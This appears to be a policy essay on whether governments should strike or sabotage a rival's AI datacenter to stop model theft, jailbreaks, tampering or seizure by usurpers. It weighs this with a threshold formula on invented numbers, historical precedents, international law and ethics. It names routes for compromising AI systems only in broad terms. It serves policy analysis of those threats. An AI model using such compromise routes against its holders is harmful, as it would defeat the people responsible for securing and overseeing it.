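The right-hand side is the threshold risk. The following numbers are invented to illustrate the formula. If *q* is 0.3, *L* is 1,000, *e* is 0.7 and *K* is 60, with *L* and *K* in the same units, the threshold is 60/210, or about 29 per cent. At a risk of 20 per cent, the average loss is 60 from waiting and 78 from striking. At 40 per cent, it is 120 from waiting and 96 from striking.

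Setting both *q* and *e* to 1 gives Patell and Guest's formula and lowers the threshold to 6 per cent. Doubts about whether the thief could use the system and whether the strike would work raise the threshold almost fivefold.

*L* should include only the harm that the third party could not have done without the holder's system. If a free open-weight model will offer the same abilities in three months, preventing a theft provides three months of safety. *K* should include whatever the observer loses when the holder's system goes down, such as help in finding software flaws.

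It is easy to overestimate *e*, because a copy of the system may already be elsewhere, and the holder may restore it from a backup or rebuild it in a year. *E* could be negative if the confusion after a strike helped a thief. If *e* is 0.35, half its value in the example, the threshold doubles to 57 per cent.

Some strikes would not be worthwhile even if compromise were certain. In the example, a strike can prevent a loss of at most 210, so an observer that expects to lose more than that by striking should not strike.

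The formula also suggests why sabotage is a likelier choice than bombing. A covert cyber operation might remove only a fifth of the risk but cost 15, which gives a threshold of 25 per cent, slightly lower than for the more effective attack. A government could therefore persuade itself to attempt sabotage that does little good because the cost seems low. The cost will be higher if the holder traces the operation back to the government.

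### Small annual risks

Security experts are more likely to think in terms of annual risk. If the risk is the same each year and the years are independent, an annual risk of 5 per cent gives a five-year risk of 23 per cent, which is below the 29 per cent threshold. An annual risk of 10 per cent gives a five-year risk of 41 per cent, which is well above it. The five-year risk reaches the threshold when the annual risk is about 6.5 per cent.

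No outsider can measure a rival's security that precisely. Two competent analysts could read the same evidence, and one could put the annual risk at 5 per cent and the other at 10. The government would wait or attack depending on which analyst it believed.

The choice of period matters as much. A longer period raises the cumulative risk; for example, an annual risk of 5 per cent comes to about 40 per cent over ten years. It should also lower *e*, because a rival is likely to rebuild within ten years of a single strike. An official who lengthens the period without lowering *e* can make almost any strike look worthwhile.

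The comparison so far is between striking now and never striking, but the observer could also wait a year and then decide. At an annual risk of 10 per cent, a year's delay carries an expected loss of 30, of which a strike would have prevented 21. During that year, however, the observer may learn that a strike is unnecessary, perhaps because the holder has fixed its security, and so avoid the loss of 60 from striking. Waiting is better if the chance of this exceeds about 35 per cent. That threshold is fairly low for a holder that is actively working on its security.

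The threshold also means that the holder need not eliminate the risk. Patell and Guest make this point about American restraint, where slightly more confidence may be enough to keep a rival from starting a war. In the example, cutting the holder's annual risk from 10 to 5 per cent would remove the case for a strike, provided the observer knew about the reduction.

### Comparing the routes

The routes differ most in how much a strike could achieve and in whether something cheaper would do as well.

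| Route | Does a copy leave? | Warning for the observer | Can the holder repair it? | Does a strike still help afterwards? | Cheaper response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | Yes | Little, since copying may take only hours or days | No, though it can protect the next version | Only by keeping the next version from the thief | Warn the holder, prepare defences, pursue the thief |
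| Jailbreak | No | Fairly good if the model is on public sale | Yes, though users will find others | Rarely, since the holder can suspend access faster | Ask the holder to block it or suspend the model |
| Stolen access | Not at first, but it can lead to theft | Little | Usually, once it knows whose access the intruder has | Only while the intruder is still active and the holder won't act | Warn the holder, block traffic from the service |
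| Tampering | No | Very little | Yes, if it can identify a clean version | It stops the model but leaves the flawed software in place | Stop using the model, tell the holder |
| Inside seizure | Probably, if the usurpers expect to lose the datacenter | Good for an open coup, almost none for a secret loyalty | Not while the usurpers are in charge | Yes, by depriving the usurpers of computing power | Support the incumbents, or bargain with the new holder |

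Jailbreaks and tampering hardly ever justify an attack, because the observer would incur *K* to do what the holder can easily do itself. The same is true of stolen access, unless the holder refuses to act. Any easy measure that halves the risk beforehand, which could include help with security, doubles how high the original risk must be for a strike to be worthwhile, from 29 to 57 per cent in the example.

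Theft is different because the holder cannot undo it, so stopping it beforehand is worth more. The observer can strike years ahead because it believes the holder is careless. That strike would be preventive, and the case for it would depend on the unreliable annual estimates. Or the observer can wait for a report that a theft is under way, which would make the strike preemptive.

With the invented error rates used earlier, a single warning of a theft had a 25 per cent chance of being right, and two independent warnings had an 84 per cent chance. If the threshold for a strike is 29 per cent, one warning is not quite enough and two are more than enough. But *e* is much lower for a theft in progress, because the strike has to arrive before the copying ends. If it would arrive in time only three times in ten, the threshold rises to 67 per cent. If it would arrive in time less than one time in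 five, the strike is not justified even when the theft is certain. Waiting for a second warning therefore improves the evidence but makes the strike less likely to arrive in time. An observer could avoid this problem by preparing a cyber operation that can interrupt the holder's outgoing traffic immediately, but the tool would sit inside the holder's network for years and the holder might find it.

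In an open coup, the observer can see that a compromise is happening. Usurpers who hold the datacenter can use the system at once, so *q* is higher, and they cannot easily replace the computing power if they lose it. If *q* and *e* are both 0.6, the threshold is only 17 per cent. By the formula, the case for a strike is strongest when the usurpers are known enemies of the observer. But the cost of 60 is hard to believe if the country has nuclear weapons.

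Preemption is therefore plausible when the observer has good evidence of a theft it could still interrupt, or when people who mean the observer harm capture a datacenter. It could also be plausible when the holder knows about a takeover and refuses to end it. In all three cases, the observer needs a means of attack that is very unlikely to start a war.

### What RAND has found about preventive attack

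Burdette and Demelash developed a framework for preventive attacks on AGI projects and applied it to three scenarios. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes their four variables from the version RAND published: the nature of the expected shift in power, how well the available preventive strategies work, what those strategies cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway. The effectiveness and cost of the strategies correspond to *e* and *K*, and the shift in power corresponds roughly to *L*. The fourth variable has no exact counterpart, but an observer that expects the third party to attack it eventually will set *q* high.

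Burdette and Demelash conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, as does the later version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Both versions find an attack relatively more likely when a state wants to preserve a monopoly on AGI than when it wants to prevent one. According to the passages Clark quotes, the odds are highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind can hope to catch up, so it has less reason to attack.

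A theft by another state usually meets these conditions only in part. The thief is not first, and it has no monopoly because the holder still has the original. One defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, counts stealing weights as a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap between rivals.

An observer with its own AGI might be more alarmed by a theft. Suppose that only the observer and the holder have AGI, and a hostile third state is about to steal the holder's. Burdette and Demelash's finding about monopolies suggests that the two leading states might be more willing to use force than a state with no advantage to preserve. They would most obviously use it against the thief. The observer would attack the holder instead only if it could not find the thief or did not dare to attack it.

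Their finding that war is unlikely probably applies at least as strongly to the fear of theft. A state that fears its rival has to believe that the rival will build AGI and misuse it, while a state that fears theft has to believe that the rival will build AGI, that someone will steal it, and that the thief will be able to misuse it. However, their finding is about war, and a state might think that it could sabotage a datacenter without starting one.

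*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) first models the race between the United States and China, the two countries most likely to be involved, as a prisoner's dilemma. In this kind of game, each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, though both would gain from cooperating. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. Root then adds repeated play, the option of a preemptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that come with AGI breakthroughs. Each addition makes the rivalry less stable. The effect of repeated play is surprising, because the prospect of meeting again usually makes cooperation easier in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

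The last version of Root's model includes risks that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, misaligned AI and proliferation. These risks could make it worthwhile for the two rivals to cooperate against proliferation, because a terrorist group with a stolen American model might attack either country. The case for a strike is stronger when the thief threatens only the observer, as when the thief is the observer's old enemy and the holder's friend.

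In an earlier RAND model, presented in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), each country chooses between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Sabotage is not an option. Countries tend to choose the faster pace when the benefits of being first outweigh the risks they perceive. If hurried developers neglect security, which seems likely, a race raises *p* for everyone watching.

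Exercises with human players offer some evidence about how leaders might act. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game about the AI race in which governments that saw themselves falling behind sometimes used military force to keep the leader from deploying a transformative system. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in RAND's exercises on a sudden AGI breakthrough, participants who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive American response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Players do not face the consequences of a real war, and those in the board game feared the leader itself, not a thief. Still, the exercises suggest that a government that believes it has little time may skip the checks that would catch a false alarm.

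### Unknown probabilities

Nobody knows *p*, *q*, *L*, *e* or *K*, and small changes in several of them at once can greatly change the threshold. Even with the fairly moderate ranges of 30 to 120 for *K*, 500 to 2,000 for *L*, 0.1 to 0.5 for *q* and 0.4 to 0.8 for *e*, the threshold could be as low as 4 per cent, or so high that no risk of compromise, however great, would justify an attack. A government therefore can't rely on the formula to decide whether to strike, but can use it to find which belief a proposed strike depends on, and so which one most needs checking.

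Uncertainty about how large or near the danger is could make the pressure to act especially strong, but it could also discourage leaders from taking great risks, according to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary of a study of preventive action against AI programmes.

One argument for striking is that a theft may do far more damage than expected. If there is a 1 per cent chance that a thief could do damage of 100,000 instead of 1,000, the average loss roughly doubles, and the risk of compromise at which a strike looks worthwhile falls to about 14 per cent. That reasoning is sound, but it applies equally to the strike, which has its own small chance of ending in catastrophe, so a government that counts the worst case for theft has to count it for the strike too.

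A second problem is that the risk of a mistaken attack grows with the number of observers. Suppose ten governments watch the same holder, and each has a 5 per cent chance of overestimating the danger badly enough to attack when it shouldn't. If their errors are independent, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will do so. One government can bomb a datacenter even if the other nine hold back. A government that alone wants to strike should therefore doubt its estimate, unless it has evidence that the others lack.

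### Fear of retaliation

In an attack on a nuclear power, the risk of war outweighs every other expected loss. Suppose the observer would lose 10,000 in a war, ten times the loss from a misused AI system. A 1 per cent chance that the strike leads to war then adds 100 to *K* and raises the threshold from 29 to 76 per cent. At 2 per cent, the strike is not worthwhile even if compromise is certain. In the better case of the hostile coup, with *q* and *e* at 0.6, a strike can be worthwhile at a slightly higher risk of war, but not at 3 per cent. It is hard to believe that bombing an American or Chinese datacenter would carry less than a 3 per cent chance of war.

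Wildeford and Delaney think Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. If so, those leaders would also prefer the smaller risk that someone steals an American model. Destroying the AI system would still risk nuclear war, because it would leave the holder's nuclear weapons untouched.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also questions whether a strike would work. Neither the United States nor China can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hitting a few large datacenters might delay a training project. Keeping an existing model from a thief is harder, because a model that serves customers worldwide runs in many places and the thief needs access to only one.

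The holder can also discourage a strike deliberately. In Kreps and colleagues, Mueller distinguishes denial, which makes an attack unlikely to succeed, punishment, which means worse consequences for the attacker, and inducements, which make leaving the holder alone more attractive. Denial lowers *e*, and punishment raises *K*. Mueller warns that punishment works poorly against covert attacks, since the victim may not know whom to punish. Clark reports that RAND suggests dispersed, hardened and redundant datacenters, so that a developer doesn't depend on a few vulnerable sites. This form of denial makes the system harder to destroy, but it can backfire if each site keeps a copy of the weights, because the system is then easier to steal.

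The risk of retaliation is a weaker objection to sabotaging an AI system held by a small country, or by a company whose government would not fight for it, because an observer might expect few consequences. Such holders may also have worse security than the leading developers. If strikes of this kind happen, these holders are the most likely victims.

### Resilience at home

An observer can also reduce *L*, the harm that a misused system would do to it, without doing anything to the rival. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes something close to this for the United States. Under this strategy, the country would make its AI industry and infrastructure more resilient and prepare defences against rapidly changing AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race to AGI or slow it down. The strategy draws on the developments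 that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) also argues for putting resilience and risk management at the core of national AI strategy.

An observer that fears theft could, for example, repair software flaws faster, keep hospitals and power grids able to run without their networks, and build up its capacity to detect and treat new diseases. For the observer that faces an annual risk of 10 per cent, the expected loss over five years is 123 if it does nothing and 97, including the cost of the attack, if it strikes. If these measures halve the harm that a thief could do, the expected loss is 61 plus whatever they cost. They are better than the strike as long as they cost less than about 35.

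The measures also protect against more than one theft. A strike deals with one holder's system, so the observer would have to strike again for each new developer with poor security. A hospital that can run offline is safer whichever model the attacker uses, including one that the observer's own companies have built or that someone has published. The measures also protect the observer if the theft has already happened without anyone noticing.

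Resilience takes years to build, though, so a government that learns today of a theft in progress cannot rely on defenses it has only planned, such as a vaccine factory due to open in 2030. Resilience also works better against some threats than others, since repairing software is easier than protecting a population from an engineered pathogen.

It could also make an observer bolder. If the holder's most likely retaliation is a cyberattack, an observer with well-protected networks has less to fear from it, so *K* falls along with *L*. If both fall by half, the threshold stays at 29 per cent. The fear of nuclear retaliation would remain, since patching software would not make a nuclear war bearable. If the holder has no nuclear weapons, a well-protected observer has less need to strike but may also lose less by striking.

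## Past attacks on weapons that a third party might have seized, and the law on them

Governments have sometimes attacked weapons because they feared someone else would get them. Britain did this twice to countries it was not fighting, at Copenhagen in 1807 and at Mers-el-Kébir in 1940. Israel did something similar in Syria in December 2024. No outside state attacked during the nuclear crises in Algeria, the Soviet Union and Russia, so the British and Israeli attacks are better evidence of what an outside state gains and loses by attacking.

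### Copenhagen, 1807

Denmark was neutral in the summer of 1807 and had a large navy. Napoleon had just defeated Russia, and on 7 July he and Emperor Alexander I signed a peace and a secret alliance at Tilsit. According to Munch-Petersen's *The secret intelligence from Tilsit*, the alliance meant that Russia would probably join the war against Britain by the end of the year, and the two emperors would then force Denmark, Portugal and Sweden to do the same.

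The British government had not seen this treaty. In the early hours of 22 July, George Canning, the foreign secretary, received a report of an earlier conversation in which Napoleon had proposed a naval league against Britain and Alexander had said nothing in reply. The report came from the comte d'Antraigues, a French exile in London, who said he had it from a letter by one of Alexander's aides. Munch-Petersen considers whether d'Antraigues made up some or all of the letter.

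In private, Canning was careful about the report, which he passed to his ambassador in Russia with the words "Ascertain the facts, if possible". But the first ships sailed for Denmark on 30 July, long before an answer could have arrived. A British agent whom the ambassador sent home from the Baltic in early July had taken up to three weeks to reach London. In Parliament the following winter, ministers were much more definite. The home secretary spoke of "secret engagements" in the treaty to use the Danish and Portuguese fleets against Britain. Canning conceded he did not have the secret articles, but insisted he had been told their substance. He refused to name his source, and the former prime minister Lord Grenville concluded that no such articles existed.

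The report cannot have started the expedition, because by 18 July ministers had already decided to send an envoy to ask for the Danish fleet, and the Admiralty had ordered more than fifty ships to sail. Earlier reports of a French plan to invade the Danish province of Holstein had alarmed ministers.

The envoy, Francis Jackson, offered Denmark an alliance, a subsidy, the protection of 21 British warships and the return of its fleet after the war. The Danes refused, and he gave up on 15 August, about two weeks after leaving England. British troops landed the next day, and from 2 to 5 September they bombarded Copenhagen. They killed about 195 civilians and burned more than a thousand buildings. Denmark surrendered 18 ships of the line, the largest warships of the time, but only four saw active service in the British navy. Denmark then joined Napoleon and fought Britain until 1814.

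Canning's defenders can point out that he was right about Napoleon's intentions. On 31 July, before he could have known that the British had sailed, Napoleon ordered his foreign minister to tell the Danes to prepare for war with Britain or face invasion. But the Danes rejected both his demands and Britain's, and most of their army was in Holstein to keep the French out. History Today's *Canning and the Danes, 1807* criticizes Canning's biographers for accepting his account too readily. In UPI's *Study* (2007), Munch-Petersen compares the attack to the invasion of Iraq, as another preemptive war based on "shaky intelligence and the credulity of politicians".

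Denmark's crown prince had ordered the commander of Copenhagen, Ernst Peymann, to burn the ships so that they could not be captured. Peymann did not do it, and nobody knows why.

### Mers-el-Kébir, 1940

France signed armistices with Germany and Italy between 22 and 24 June 1940. Both enemies declared that they did not intend to use the French fleet in the war. Admiral François Darlan, who commanded the fleet, promised the British that he would never surrender it and secretly ordered his officers to keep the ships out of enemy hands.

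The British government doubted Darlan's ability to keep the French fleet out of German and Italian hands more than it doubted his sincerity. According to *Legitimising violence in the British attack on the French fleet at Mers-el-Kébir* (Varley, 2024), the Admiralty told the French navy that it accepted Darlan's good faith but feared he would be unable to resist if the Germans or Italians tried to seize the ships. An observer is in the same position if it trusts the holder of an AI system but doubts that the holder can keep the system secure. Some ministers and diplomats, however, thought the French leaders had already betrayed Britain by making peace.

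On 3 July a British squadron arrived off Mers-el-Kébir, a French naval base in Algeria, with an ultimatum for Admiral Gensoul. He could sail with the British and fight on, sail to a British port and send his crews home, or sail to the French West Indies, where the ships would be disarmed or perhaps entrusted to the United States. If he refused all of these, he had to sink his ships within six hours. In the ultimatum, which Churchill read to Parliament the next day, Britain promised that after the war it would return any ships that had gone to British ports or pay for any damage (Hansard (1940)).

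Gensoul refused, and at 5.53 p.m. the British opened fire. They killed 1,297 French servicemen and wounded 351, sank one battleship and damaged five other ships. The battleship *Strasbourg* escaped to Toulon, in southern France. Three days later British aircraft attacked a large warship that had run aground in the first attack, according to the navy minister's statement to Parliament on 9 July (Hansard (1940)).

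The French government may not have known the full offer. Gensoul reported a choice between internment and battle, leaving out the West Indies option. An Irish diplomat found that the French press and official announcements left it out too, mentioning only joining the British or scuttling the ships (Documents on Irish Foreign Policy). The French navy also complained that six hours was too short to weigh anchor (United Press Association, *Oran Battle Still in Progress*).

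Several British admirals opposed the attack. The head of the navy, Sir Dudley Pound, warned on 24 June that the gains would not be worth the likely losses, and his staff predicted that an attack would turn French crews against Britain and prompt Germany to seize the other ships. Churchill told Parliament that the Cabinet had been unanimous, which may be true, but he did not mention the admirals' opposition.

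Events at Alexandria, in Egypt, suggest that more time might have saved lives. Admiral Godfroy, who commanded a French squadron there, faced similar demands. He asked for 48 hours, and London refused. The British commander, Andrew Cunningham, ignored an order to hurry and kept negotiating. Godfroy broke off talks when he heard about Mers-el-Kébir, but Cunningham appealed directly to the French sailors. Under pressure from his crews, Godfroy agreed to empty his fuel tanks and make his ships unfit for combat, and the standoff ended without deaths. At Mers-el-Kébir, the British Cabinet had decided to accept disarmament in port if the French proposed it, but not to offer it.

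The comparison is not quite fair to the British at Mers-el-Kébir. Godfroy's ships were in a harbour full of British warships and could expect no help, but Gensoul had called for reinforcements, and waiting until morning could have meant a much larger battle.

Churchill also wanted the attack to show the world, and especially the United States, that Britain would fight on. Varley reports that the American response was overwhelmingly favourable. She accepts that Britain could not risk its safety on verbal promises, but thinks the way it used force was as much a political choice as a military one. The National Interest's *When Winston Churchill Bombed France* defends Churchill's judgement against that of his admirals, who at first wanted to rely on Darlan's word without considering that Germany might blackmail France.

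France soon responded to the attack by breaking off diplomatic relations, considering a declaration of war and moving closer to Germany. The historian George Melton argued in 2015 that the attack also failed tactically. It disabled few modern ships, and it led the French to gather ships at Toulon from North Africa, where they had been beyond Germany's reach.

### Toulon, 1942

Germany tried to capture the fleet in November 1942, after the Allies had landed in North Africa. German troops entered Toulon at four in the morning on the 27th. The main force got lost in the dockyard and fell an hour behind schedule, and French sentries delayed it further by pretending to need paperwork. The crews sank or blew up 77 vessels, including three battleships and seven cruisers. The Germans captured three disarmed destroyers, four badly damaged submarines and some small craft. Darlan wrote to Churchill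 within days that this proved he had been right in 1940.

Toulon is good evidence that the French navy had meant its promise, but weaker evidence that the promise had been safe to rely on, because the crews might have failed if the Germans had not got lost. If the promise had a 75 per cent chance of holding in 1940, it would probably have held, as it did, but Britain would still have run a one in four risk of facing the French battleships in German hands during an invasion. The Germans did capture French ships at Bizerte, in Tunisia, in late 1942. Peymann's failure to burn the Danish fleet is another reason for doubt.

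French behaviour in 1942 is also limited evidence of what the French would have done in 1940. In 1940 Germany seemed to have won the war, and French officers might have given in to threats that they resisted two years later. But by 1942 the British attack had made French sailors more hostile to Britain, and they still kept the ships from Germany.

### Syria, 2024

Rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), a former ally of al-Qaeda, took Damascus on 8 December 2024, and President Bashar al-Assad fled to Russia. Israel began bombing his arsenals almost immediately. Two days later its military said it had carried out about 480 strikes on airfields, air defences, missile stores, weapons factories and warships, and estimated that it had destroyed 70 to 80 per cent of Syria's strategic military capability. Gideon Saar, the foreign minister, said Israel was attacking suspected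 chemical weapons and long-range rockets to keep them from extremists.

Israel and Syria had formally been at war for decades, and Israel had often bombed Iranian arms shipments in Syria. But it had left most of the Syrian army's own weapons alone while Assad controlled them, presumably because it could deter him, and it attacked them when it no longer knew who would have them.

Israel had good intelligence on where the weapons were and on the departure of their guards, but poor intelligence on what the new rulers would do. It published no evidence that they were preparing an attack. It issued no ultimatum, and in the first hours it would have been hard to identify anyone who could accept one. However, the rebels had said they would not use chemical weapons, and within days their leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, said he was working with international organisations to secure the sites.

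Few deaths were reported in the first days, since many of Assad's soldiers had deserted their bases. Sharaa said Syria was too exhausted for another war. Israel also sent troops into the buffer zone on the Golan Heights and continued bombing Syria in 2025. The head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons warned that strikes on chemical sites could spread contamination and destroy evidence. The new government later let the organisation's inspectors visit suspected sites, so cooperation might have dealt with at least some of the chemical weapons.

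The best argument for acting quickly comes from Libya, where looters emptied Muammar Gaddafi's arsenals in 2011 and the weapons spread across the Sahel. Israel could not know that Sharaa's government would be more cautious than its origins suggested. But the fact that no war followed is weak evidence that such strikes are safe, because Syria, unlike a country with nuclear weapons, had almost nothing left to retaliate with.

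### Why a model is harder to deny than a ship

Britain's seizure of the Danish fleet kept it from Napoleon, and the wrecks at Toulon were of little use to Germany. Unlike a ship, an AI model can be copied, so destroying the developer's copy leaves any stolen copy intact.

This affects every alternative to a strike. Gensoul could have sailed to Martinique, and the British could have counted his ships when they arrived. A developer that hands its model to a neutral country, however, may keep a backup, and an inspector who watches it delete the weights cannot tell whether that was the last copy. The settlement at Alexandria would be easier to imitate, because it disabled the ships without taking them away. A developer could switch off the chips that run the model, or an inspector could seal them. Chips, like ships, take time to build, but a thief who had the weights could run the model on other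 chips.

A navy that captures a battleship needs a trained crew, spare parts and the right ammunition to use it, and French ships used equipment that did not match Germany's or Italy's. Someone who steals an AI model also needs engineers and chips, but may already have both.

Scuttling may be easier for a developer than for a navy. The crews at Toulon needed time to open valves and set charges, but staff at a datacenter could erase an encryption key in seconds and make the stored weights unreadable. However, the staff would have to know that someone was taking the weights, whereas the sailors at Toulon could hear the tanks.

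A night strike on a datacenter might kill a handful of people, whereas the attack at Mers-el-Kébir killed nearly 1,300. The lower death toll makes such a strike easier to justify, but also easier to order on bad evidence.

### Self-defence and imminence

Britain's two attacks came before the United Nations Charter of 1945, which forbids states to use force against each other except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. The Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments and lawyers think this also covers an attack that is about to happen, though others disagree.

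Those who accept anticipatory self-defence usually start from the *Caroline* case, in which Britain attacked a ship from a country it was not fighting. In December 1837 rebels against British rule in Canada were using the *Caroline*, an American steamer, to carry men and supplies across the Niagara River. British forces crossed to the American side at night, set the ship on fire and sent it towards the falls. At least one American died. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that the force used must not be unreasonable or excessive. Lord Ashburton, the British envoy, broadly accepted this standard in 1842 but argued that Britain had met it.

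Copenhagen fails Webster's test. The British had weeks to deliberate, and no French soldier was near the Danish ships. Mers-el-Kébir comes closer. Varley thinks it met the requirements of imminence and proportionality, but this seems doubtful. The Germans had the means to threaten the ships, but Britain had no evidence that the Germans were about to seize them, and Cunningham's success shows that Britain had some choice of means. In Syria, the arsenals really had changed hands, but it is unclear what attack on Israel was imminent. Ben Saul, a UN expert on human rights and counter-terrorism, said that international law gave Israel no basis for disarming another country preemptively.

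Webster's test is hard for an observer to meet in the AI case because a theft may be minutes away while the attack it makes possible is a year away. The observer would have to wait for the attack, and by then striking the holder would no longer help.

Some lawyers therefore ask whether the state would have another chance to defend itself. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed principles for judging imminence by factors that include the probability of an attack, the scale of the harm and the likelihood of other opportunities to act in self-defense. An observing state could argue for a brief strike to interrupt a thief who has started copying the weights, because that could be its last opportunity. It would still have to show that the thief was likely to attack, and a general worry about a rival's careless security would not be enough.

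### Hosts that are unwilling or unable to act

Self-defence normally permits force against the attacker, and the weapon's holder has not attacked anyone. Some states claim that they may also use force in a country whose government is unwilling or unable to stop an armed group there from attacking them. The United States gave this reason in 2014 for bombing the Islamic State in Syria without Syria's consent.

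Ashley Deeks, an American law professor, tried to give the claim firmer limits in "'Unwilling or Unable'" (2012). She traces it to the law of neutrality, under which a state at war could act against enemy forces in neutral territory if the neutral country did not stop them. In her version, the threatened state should first seek the consent or cooperation of the host state. It should ask the host to deal with the threat and give it enough time to do so. It should also reasonably assess how much control the host has and whether the host's own plan would work, taking into account the two states' past dealings.

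Deeks found over a century of practice that resembled the test, but acknowledged that she had found no clear case of states following it because they thought the law required it. Customary law needs both the practice and that belief. Olivier Corten, a Belgian international lawyer, argued in 2016 that states as a whole had not accepted the test, since only a few had endorsed it and many had objected to it. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2005 that Uganda could not justify its operations in Congo by pointing to rebel attacks for which Congo was not responsible, but it did not decide whether states may act in self-defense against large-scale attacks by irregular forces. Critics also fear that powerful states will decide which weak states are "unable".

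The doctrine requires an actual or imminent attack by a group located in the host state, so the host's inability alone is not enough. This applies even to Syria in December 2024, which may look like the clearest case of an unable host because its government had just collapsed.

It fits AI only in part. If hijackers are using a developer's system to attack hospitals abroad, and the developer's government will not act, the situation is fairly similar to a government that tolerates an armed group. The same is true if rebels hold the datacenter and are attacking the observer from it. Before a theft, though, there is no hostile group in the holder's country to strike, so the observer would be destroying the holder's own property because someone might steal it.

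"Unable" would also cover far too many developers. According to RAND, none of them could reliably stop a leading state's best effort to steal their weights in 2024. If that were enough to justify an attack, any government could claim a right to attack any leading developer, including a government that planned to steal the weights itself.

Asking the holder first would be more useful, even for an observer that rejects the doctrine, because a request warns the holder of the danger and its answer shows whether it is able and willing to act. Adequate time to respond is harder to define for software, since a theft could be over within a day.

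### The plea of necessity

A state can excuse a breach of international law if it meets the conditions in Article 25 of the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility. The breach must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state. A state that helped to cause the danger cannot use this excuse.

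This plea seems to suit an attack on a holder that has done nothing wrong, since it does not depend on the other state's guilt. The Commission's example is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967. After other methods had failed, British aircraft bombed the wreck to burn the oil before it reached the beaches, and no government protested.

By then, though, the tanker was already wrecked and leaking. Courts have been reluctant to accept the plea when the danger is less certain. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's claim that fear of environmental damage excused it from building its part of a dam project with Slovakia. The court held that a peril can be imminent even if it is far off, provided it is certain and inevitable, but that mere fear of a possible peril is not enough. A one in three chance that someone will steal a model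 within five years is only a possible peril, even if it is high enough for the threshold formula to favour a strike.

The plea also cannot excuse a breach of the most basic rules, which include the ban on aggression. Bombing a datacenter in another country would therefore be very hard to defend this way. The plea might excuse a cyber operation that cut off a hijacked system for an hour and damaged nothing, if the holder could not be reached and the danger was certain. Lawyers disagree about which cyber operations count as force, but one that broke a power plant's turbines would probably count.

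An observer might instead call its sabotage a countermeasure, meaning an otherwise unlawful act that puts pressure on a state to stop breaking the law. This would require the holder's state to have broken the law first. States must not knowingly let others use their territory to harm other countries, so a government that ignored warnings about a hijacked system might be in breach, though one whose companies had merely been robbed probably would not be. Countermeasures also must not involve force.

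These doctrines apply only to states. A company that broke into a rival's network to disable its model would probably be committing a crime, even if it had good reasons.

### Consent

Consent is the safest legal ground, because a state can permit another to do on its territory what would otherwise be unlawful. The permission must come from someone entitled to give it, and the other state must stay within its terms. If a government allows a foreign agency to shut down one hijacked datacenter, the agency may not copy the weights while it is there.

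A rival is unlikely to give a foreign power standing permission to disable its best AI system. It might agree to a narrower arrangement, such as letting that power cut a datacenter's outside connections for an hour if both sides' monitors detect the same theft. The foreign power could then respond quickly without going to war, though a thief who gained control of the cutoff switch could use it too.

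Godfroy agreed to disarm his ships at Alexandria while British guns were aimed at them. Under the modern law of treaties, an agreement that a state obtains by unlawfully threatening force is void. An observer that tells a holder to disarm its system or be bombed may get a peaceful result, as Cunningham did, but the holder could later repudiate the agreement.

### Whether it is right to harm a holder that means no harm

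Whether a strike is legal does not determine whether it is morally right. Churchill argued in 1939 that a country fighting for the rule of law could break some laws in a "supreme emergency". The philosopher Michael Walzer describes this reasoning as a sliding scale, on which a country with a just cause has more licence to break the rules the worse defeat would be. Varley objects that the moral case for defeating the Nazis did not give Britain the right to kill sailors of a country that had stopped fighting.

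Philosophers who write about self-defence often ask what makes someone liable to harm, meaning that harming them to stop a threat would not wrong them. A thief who is about to use a stolen model to kill people is plainly liable. A holder is in a different position because it would not do the killing itself.

Suppose the holder's managers knew that engineers kept the weights on their laptops, and ignored repeated warnings because good security would have slowed them down. They can hardly complain if someone destroys their model to prevent a massacre, and it would be fair for them to bear the loss. But it would not be fair to everyone a strike would hurt. The night guard at the datacenter did not set the security policy, and neither did the patients of a hospital that relies on the model. Similarly, the 1,297 men who died at Mers-el-Kébir had not negotiated the armistice.

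The holder may instead have been careful and unlucky. The philosopher Jeff McMahan gives the example of a driver who maintains his car and drives carefully, but loses control in a freak accident and is about to hit a pedestrian. McMahan thinks the pedestrian may kill the driver in self-defence if there is no other way, because the driver chose an activity that he knew could endanger others. A developer that builds a very dangerous system makes a similar choice, even if its security is excellent. On this view, the developer has accepted some of the risk that others might have to stop it.

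The comparison goes too far, though, because the driver's own car is about to hit the pedestrian, while a stolen model harms people only if a thief decides to use it. A closer case is a careful driver whose car a thief might steal and drive into a crowd. Few people would think it right to kill the driver beforehand. Judith Jarvis Thomson thought that people may save themselves by killing an innocent person who is about to kill them, but not by killing a bystander. The holder's employees are much more like bystanders.

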